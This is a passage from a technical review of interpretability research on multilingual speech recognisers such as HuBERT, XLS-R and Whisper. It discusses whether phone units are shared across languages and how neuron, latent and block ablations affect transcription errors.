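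De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Is More?*, removed the last blocks from a phone recogniser based on XLSR-53 and tested it on Sardinian. Removing two blocks lowered the phone error rate from 36.7% to 35.4%, but removing four raised it to 50%. The improvement of 1.3 points could be due to chance, since the test used only 48 short utterances. Fifty-three phonemes were correct one or two blocks before the end and wrong in the final output, most often /u/, which the recogniser tended to replace with a similar vowel. The last blocks may have biased the output towards the sound patterns of other languages, but the study did not measure which language the recogniser inferred.

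### One unit or two behind the same output

The language edit doesn't show whether a recogniser has separate units for each language. Suppose r is 1 whenever the speaker produces any kind of "r", and e and f are the encoder's evidence for English and French. Here are two invented recognisers:

| | English inferred (e = 1, f = 0) | Edited to French (e = 0, f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared unit, r** | | |
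| Score for [ɹ]: r + e | 2 | 1 |
| Score for [ʁ]: r + f | 1 | 2 |
| **Separate units** | | |
| English "r" unit: max(0, r + e − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| French "r" unit: max(0, r + f − 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both recognisers write [ɹ] before the edit and [ʁ] after it. One has a single unit for "r" and selects the symbol by language at the output, while the other has a separate "r" unit for each language.

Correct output on shared phonemes is equally ambiguous. If the recogniser still gets /t/ right after an edit from English to French, it may have one unit for /t/ in both languages, or separate English and French units that lead to the same symbol. Telling which is the case requires looking at the units themselves.

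### Indirect evidence on shared units

No published study appears to have tested whether the same neuron or SAE latent in a multilingual speech encoder, such as XLS-R, MMS or Whisper, responds to one phone in two languages. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) describes neuron-level evaluations of such models as scarce.

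The nearest recent evidence concerns whole vectors. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, De Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) trained HuBERT on 500 hours each of English and French and measured how often the vectors closest to a phone's vector came from the same language. A value of 0.5 means the languages are completely mixed, and 1 means they are fully separate. The highest value in any HuBERT layer was about 0.51, and values were also close to 0.5 in XLSR-53 and two other multilingual encoders. Yet a linear probe could identify the language of a whole recording with less than 1% error.

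Both results are possible because a small, consistent difference between languages hardly affects distances in a space with many dimensions. Suppose each of the 768 dimensions varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and French vectors are shifted by 3 along one of them. A probe that used this dimension would identify the language of a single vector 93% of the time. But the typical distance between an English and a French vector would be 39.3, compared with 39.2 between two English vectors, so the two languages would be almost perfectly mixed among a vector's nearest neighbours.

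For the same reason, a few neurons could be active only for French [m] even when neighbourhoods are mixed. The measure also doesn't use phone labels, so the English neighbours of a French [m] could be examples of [n].

De Seyssel and colleagues also found that a model can get better at distinguishing the languages while keeping them mixed. Adding a language classifier to HuBERT's first training stage left the neighbourhood value at 0.52. The error rate in distinguishing phones fell from 11.6% to 10.4%, slightly better than the 10.8% for models trained on 1,000 hours of one language. But the error rate also fell to 11.1% in a control with shuffled language labels, and each kind of model was trained only three times, so the benefit for phones is uncertain.

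Conneau and colleagues studied how languages share the codebooks of XLSR, the lists of coded sounds from which the model picks the content of hidden frames during training. They counted how often each language used each of the 640 entries. Related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, had similar patterns, while Cantonese shared relatively few entries with the others. This analysis also had no phone labels, so it could not show whether two languages used an entry for the same sound. They could use it equally often for different sounds, or both use it for [m] but at different rates because [m] is more common in one of them. The entries encode the output of the convolutional layers, before the Transformer blocks add context, so they reveal little about units deeper in the encoder.

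*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* comes closer to comparing units, although it studies emotion rather than phones. It selected the 0.5% of neurons most sensitive to emotion separately in each of eight languages. For most pairs of languages, less than 10% of the neurons selected in at least one language were selected in both. This overlap is small, but two random selections of the same size would overlap by only about 0.25%. The neurons' selectivity scores were also positively correlated between languages, so many neurons just below the cut-off in one language may have been just above it in another.

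### A direct test for one phone

A test for phones could use bilingual speakers, so that the voice and microphone are the same in both languages:

1. Record the speakers in English and French, and have phoneticians label the phones by hand.
2. In half of the English recordings, find the neurons that best distinguish [m] from all other phones.
3. Measure how well those neurons distinguish [m] in the other half of the English recordings and in the French ones.
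4. Repeat the procedure, selecting the neurons in French.

Testing the neurons on the held-out half of the English data shows how much of any drop in performance comes from selecting them on limited data. The neurons are shared between the two languages if they work almost as well in French as on that half. If they do no better than random neurons in French, the encoder uses different neurons for French.

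[m] is a good starting point because it sounds much the same in both languages. /p/ would show whether a shared unit follows the phone or the phoneme, since French /p/ is normally unaspirated:

| Unit for | English "spin" [p] | English "pin" [pʰ] | French "pain" [p] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone [p] in both languages | active | inactive | active |
| The phoneme /p/ in both languages | active | active | active |
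| The phoneme /p/ in English only | active | active | inactive |

The same test would work with SAE latents, but a latent that responds only to French [m] would be weaker evidence of separate units for each language than a neuron that does. Even if the encoder represents French [m] as the sum of a direction for [m] and a direction for French, the sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for the combination, as it can for the combination of bilabial and nasal.

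Combining the test with the language edit could settle whether the recogniser uses the same neurons for the two kinds of "r", English [ɹ] and French [ʁ]. Researchers would select neurons for English [ɹ] in the blocks after the first edit, switch the inferred language to French, and see which neurons are active on the same frames. If the English neurons stay active while the output changes to [ʁ], the two languages share them. If they become inactive and the neurons for French [ʁ] become active instead, the recogniser has separate units and the inferred language determines which it uses.

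## What happens to recognition when units are removed

A neuron that is active for [m] in both English and French may still make no difference to the transcript. Researchers can test this by switching it off and checking which words the recogniser then gets wrong. Measuring the overall error rate is not enough, because a rise could come from damage to every sound. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed the hidden units, one at a time, from a small network that reads a word as phonemes and repeats it. Removing either of two units caused a large increase in errors, and removing one of them, unit 49, raised the error rate to as much as 80%. But unit 49 did not stand for any phoneme. Without it, the network stopped too early, so it made the most errors on long words.

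### A selective ablation test

A test for [m] has to record errors on [m], on similar phones and on unrelated ones:

1. Select the units for [m] using one set of recordings.
2. Have the recogniser transcribe a second set, with the words "met", "net", "bet" and "set", and count the errors on each first consonant.
3. Switch the units off and transcribe the second set again, without retraining anything.
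4. Repeat step 3 with many random sets of units, each of the same size and from the same blocks.

The four words are all real and differ only in their first sound. These invented error rates show what the test could distinguish:

| Units switched off | [m] | [n] | [b] | [s] | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | mixed |
| Random set | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% | mixed |
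| Units for [m] | 45% | 7% | 6% | 5% | "net" or "bet" for "met" |
| Units for nasality | 45% | 43% | 6% | 5% | "bet" for "met", "debt" for "net" |
| Units that affect everything | 45% | 44% | 46% | 43% | garbled words |

The error rate for [m] is the same in the last three rows, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests a toy network, defines ablation specificity as the effect on the target divided by the average effect on everything else. A value near 1 means general damage. In the table, removing the units for [m] adds 40 percentage points to the error rate for [m] and an average of 1 point to the others, so the specificity is 40. It is 3.1 for the nasality units and 1.0 for the units that affect everything. But removing units for bilabial place, which would damage recognition of [m] and [b], could also give a specificity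 of 3.1, so the ratio can't replace the full table.

The random sets should also be about as active as the selected units, since removing units that are almost always inactive does little harm, whatever they represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes such a control for SAE latents in text models, in which each random set matched the selected latents in size and in how often and how strongly they were active. In all 12 combinations of task and model, removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than removing the matched sets did.

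No published study appears to have run this kind of test for a single phone in a speech recogniser. The edit of the inferred language comes close because it used random subspaces as a control and counted phoneme errors, but it targeted a language rather than a phone.

### Pruning around the property neurons

Lin and colleagues mostly removed MelHuBERT neurons that they had not linked to phones. In their first experiment, they kept the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch and pruned the rest, about 80% of all neurons. They then continued the model's original training until it stopped improving. For comparison, they pruned the neurons with the smallest incoming and outgoing weights from another copy of the model. The copy that kept its property neurons lost less performance in phone recognition, speaker identification and pitch reconstruction.

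The second experiment started from a copy of MelHuBERT that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise phones. This time they protected only the phone neurons, and alternated between pruning and retraining until about 5% of the neurons remained, roughly 154 per layer. Protecting the phone neurons again gave better phone recognition.

Keeping phone neurons therefore works better than keeping neurons with large weights, at least if the model can retrain afterwards. This doesn't show that recognition depends on phone neurons, because if Lin and colleagues had removed them instead, other neurons might have taken over during retraining. Some of the benefit in the first experiment could also come from the gender and pitch neurons. Property neurons must often be among the most active in their layer, so a random set of equally active neurons might have done just as well.

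Lin and colleagues report a direct removal only for gender. They took a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers and set the output weights of the neurons for one gender to zero, so that those neurons no longer added anything to the vector. They did not retrain it. Identification errors rose by these amounts:

| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
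| Male | 22.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Female | 4.1 points | 18.6 points |

The ablation specificity is about 10 for the male neurons and 4.5 for the female ones. The experiment had no random control, but each set partly serves as a control for the other, since each removal did most of its damage to the intended group. The same procedure would work in a phone recogniser. Erasing the neurons for each of 39 phones in turn would produce a 39-by-39 table that would make a cluster of errors on [m], [n] and [ŋ] easy to see.

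Kawamura and colleagues compared switching off class-specific neurons in their general audio model with switching off random ones. For music genres, switching off an equal number of random neurons had no effect on accuracy, while switching off the selected ones changed it and sometimes improved it, as for country and pop. For emotions, they switched off the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness, and random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Removing phone units could also improve recognition of some phones. If a recogniser often wrote "met" for "bet", removing its units for [m] might reduce the errors on [b].

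### Removing the letter "A" from HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues ranked the 6,144 SAE latents of HuBERT's last layer by how well each one separated "A" from the other vowels, and removed them in that order. After each removal, they retrained a classifier on the remaining latents and measured how well it recognised each vowel. They used the same recordings as in their vowel test, in which five speakers say the names of letters.

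Removing the first 1,152 latents (19%) almost entirely eliminated the classifier's ability to recognise "A". It still recognised the other vowels well, scoring above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, until more than 27% of the latents (about 1,660) were gone. Some latents are therefore more important for "A" than for the other vowels, but the margin is modest, because 1,152 is more than two thirds of the number that could be removed before recognition of the other vowels suffered.

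The number also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing only 160 to 400 latents had a comparable effect. Aparin and colleagues consider this lower number too optimistic, because the penalty can prevent the classifier from using information that is still there. But they note that the classifier without a penalty was unstable, since there were more latents than training recordings.

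Neither number measures how many latents a recogniser needs for a vowel. A classifier retrained after every removal can use whatever information remains. A finished recogniser has fixed weights, so if it relied on 20 particular latents for [m], removing them would cause errors even if a thousand others carried the same information. Aparin and colleagues scored only the classifier and did not check whether any transcript changed.

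### The baseline for ablating latents in Whisper

Researchers have to put the SAE inside the recogniser to see how removing a latent affects a transcript. Inserting the SAE that Aparin and colleagues trained for Whisper-small raised the word error rate from 5.1% to 5.2% before any latents were removed, so 5.2% is the right baseline for measuring the effect of an ablation.

The extra 0.1 points amount to only one more error per thousand words, but losing a rare phone could raise the error rate by just as little. If [ʒ] occurred in one word in a thousand, getting every such word wrong would add only 0.1 points.

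*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes a way to avoid this cost. The researchers calculate what the SAE failed to rebuild, x − x̂, and add it back after removing the latent. If the latent has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the new vector is

x′ = (x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢdᵢ

This removes only the latent's own contribution. If no latent is removed, x′ equals x and the error rate stays at 5.1%.

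The size of the change matters as much as the choice of latents. In another experiment, Aparin and colleagues shifted 100 latents of Whisper-small that predict whether the model will detect speech where there is none. A shift of 1 raised the word error rate from 5.2% to 5.5%, while a shift of 3 raised it to 98.4%. The larger shift probably produced vectors unlike any the decoder received in training. Setting a latent to zero is safer because most latents are already zero on most frames.

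The effect of removing a unit may also depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied text models and deleted latents that are each active for a single vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 conditions. But with one family of SAEs, the item returned to nearly its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. A latent for [m] could likewise seem necessary in one SAE and redundant in another.

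### Redundant blocks

A recogniser may lose many of the units that encode a phone and still transcribe the words correctly, because other units carry the same information, later blocks rebuild it, or the decoder predicts the word from context. Experiments that remove whole encoder blocks show how much a recogniser can lose.

Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026), in *Six Layers Less*, removed each of the 32 encoder blocks of Whisper-large-v3-turbo in turn and measured the word error rate in Danish, English, German and French. Removing the first or the last block was catastrophic, but many of the others made little difference. They then removed the six least important blocks together, all from the first half of the encoder:

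| Language | All 32 blocks | Six blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| German | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| French | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Danish | 23.9% | 32.1% |
| Average | 18.2% | 21.9% |

The model was not retrained at this stage. The six blocks contain about 30,700 feed-forward neurons, going by the count for Whisper-large-v3, whose encoder also has 32 blocks. Many of these neurons are probably selective for speech sounds, yet removing all of them raised the English error rate by only 1.2 points. The true increase may be somewhat larger, because Aagaard and Detlefsen chose the blocks using the same recordings on which they measured the error rate.

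The error rate depended heavily on which blocks were removed. In a further test of 50 random sets of six from blocks 1 to 15 (counting from 0), the average error rate rose by between 5 and 471 percentage points, depending on the set. Error rates can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If random sets of neurons vary even a fraction as much, comparing the units for [m] with a single random set would be almost meaningless.

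Removing a seventh block did at least 2.6 times as much damage as removing the first six. Redundancy could produce this jump. Suppose three blocks each add 1 to a frame's nasality, and the decoder writes "m" only if the total is at least 2. Removing any one block has no effect, but removing any two loses the [m]. Ablating neurons one at a time could miss every unit in such a group, so the test should also ablate several neurons together.

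Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, skipped single encoder blocks in two English recognisers that use Conformers, which are Transformers with added convolutional layers. Skipping any one of blocks 2 to 13 raised the word error rate by 1 to 7 points. One of the recognisers predicts a piece of text for each frame without using its earlier predictions, so its output layer can't use the sentence so far to fill in a missing sound. This recogniser's tolerance for a missing block must therefore come from the rest of the encoder.

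Skipping the last block raised the error rate by an average of 101 points in this recogniser and 92 in the other. The first then produced mostly garbled fragments that somewhat resembled the spoken words, and the second got stuck in repetition. The output layer was trained on vectors in the form that the last block produces, and it may fail on any other form even if the vectors still encode the phones. The results therefore don't show that the phone units are all in the last block, and ablating units there carries a particular risk of general damage.

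Information is also redundant across time. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) reports that a large speech language model transcribed about as well as before when, from layer 25 on, it kept only 26% of the vectors representing successive moments of the audio. By that depth, much of the speech content may already have moved into other vectors, so an encoder may tolerate less removal. Still, the result suggests that switching off a nasality unit only on the frames labelled [m] may not be enough, especially since neighbouring frames also encode that the next or previous phone is nasal.

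### Sounds that are missing from the audio

Besides passing on duplicates, later blocks may reconstruct a sound from its surroundings. *Under the Hood* (Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen, 2025) studied this by removing sounds from the recordings instead of units from the encoder. Its experiment was based on phonemic restoration in people, who usually hear a word as complete when noise replaces one of its sounds but notice the gap when silence replaces it.

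One speaker recorded 30 long English words, such as "taxonomy", and 30 invented ones, such as "nastonomy". The target sound in each was an [m], [n], [ɹ] or [l] at the start of the last syllable. Gessinger and colleagues ran several versions of each recording through Whisper large-v3 and a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, and used probes to read place, manner and voicing from the frames where the target should have been.

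Adding noise to the sound did the least harm overall. Replacing the sound with silence was worse, and replacing it with noise was worst, the opposite of what happens in people. The encoders seem to have treated the noise as speech. In the layers where the probes worked best, most of the probes' wrong predictions on the noise were fricatives (74% for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper).

The researchers used two lengths of silence. The shorter one left traces of the missing sound in its neighbours, such as the movement of the lips towards an [m]. With the shorter silence, the probes' odds of identifying the correct place of articulation were about 4 times as high as with the longer one in wav2vec 2.0, and 2.6 times as high in Whisper. Across all versions, including the clean recordings, the odds for place were also about 12 times as high in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 as in the early ones,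 and 19 times as high in Whisper's.

Wav2vec 2.0 also seems to use what it has learned about words. The odds of reading the correct manner of articulation were 2.5 times as high in real words as in invented ones. Whisper's encoder showed no such difference, perhaps because Whisper uses information about words more in its decoder.

Some of the apparent restoration may come from the probes. They did best on [n], the most common of the four sounds in their training corpus, TIMIT. A probe that tends to guess [n] when the evidence is weak would often be right by luck. The study also didn't score transcripts, so it is unclear whether the recognisers transcribed the missing sounds.

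If an encoder can partly restore an [m] that was never in the audio, it may also restore one after researchers switch off the units for [m] in an early block. A nasality probe on the later blocks would then show whether the information had come back. Including invented words in the test would make the [m] harder to restore, at least in wav2vec 2.0.

### Guesses from context

When the phonetic information is gone, a decoder can still produce a plausible word. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) passed the vectors from an intermediate block of Whisper-large-v3's encoder straight to the decoder, skipping the remaining blocks. In one extreme case, the speaker said "Yes, I need repose," but with the last six of the 32 blocks skipped, Whisper wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Aagaard and Detlefsen also removed six blocks, but from the first half of a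 similar encoder, and most English words stayed correct.

The encoder contributes to such guesses too. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 sentences with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the output of individual components, such as an attention step or a feed-forward network, with its output for white noise:

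ã = (1 − α)a + αa_noise

Noise replaces part of a component's normal output, a, and α sets how much. Changes in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 sentences (85%), and changes in the decoder did so in 126 (82%). The encoder's vectors can therefore favour [ɹ] over an [l] that the speaker said. Disrupting a component made the transcript more accurate, so an ablation that lowers the error rate doesn't prove that the removed units were useless.

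These percentages probably overstate how specific the effect is. The researchers tried every component, and the totals seem to include any sentence that at least one change corrected. With so many attempts, some would turn "rice" into "lice" by chance. They also made these changes only in sentences that Whisper had got wrong, so they did not measure how many correct words the same changes would spoil.

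The same study includes a more precise ablation, but for repetition rather than phones. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and the researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to cause this. Changing one of the decoder's 640 attention heads suppressed the repetition by 78%, which shows that one small component can control a specific kind of error in a recogniser. The experiment did not test whether any component of the encoder has such control over [m].

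A recogniser might also identify a word without first identifying all its phones. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) describes taking vectors from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, removing whatever the phoneme labels could predict, and probing the remainder for the word's identity. Removing information about sequences of three phones greatly reduced the probe's accuracy in most layers. The results were mixed in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, so some information about words may survive there without the phones. The removal was incomplete, though, since a probe could still identify phonemes better than chance.

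A phone recogniser with a simple output layer would reduce these problems because it has no separate decoder to predict words. Its encoder could still use context, as wav2vec 2.0 did for "taxonomy", but its errors would at least be phone errors.

### Errors by articulatory feature

The overall phone error rate may not show which sounds were affected. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) describes a recogniser with extra outputs for articulatory features such as voicing, place and lip rounding. With all of them, the phone error rate was 14.13%, and leaving out any one raised it by only 0.08 to 0.44 points. Particular kinds of error changed more. Leaving out the rounding output increased rounding errors by 5.7%. Leaving out the voicing output increased voicing errors and also raised rounding errors by 7.6%.

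The researchers trained these outputs on articulatory labels rather than finding them in an encoder, but an ablation study could report its errors in the same way. The voicing result is also a warning that removing something with a clear label can affect a property that seems unrelated.

De Cristofaro and colleagues sorted errors by type when they removed the last blocks from their phone recogniser. Most substitutions were between phones that differ in only one articulatory feature, such as voicing, manner or vowel height. As they removed more blocks, the model left out more phones, and deletions became the most common error when it stopped at layer 19. They had not selected the blocks for any articulatory feature, so general damage can also produce many errors in a single feature. If removing supposed nasality units increases errors such as "bet" for "met", that would therefore be evidence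 for nasality units only if random removals that do as much damage overall cause fewer of these errors.
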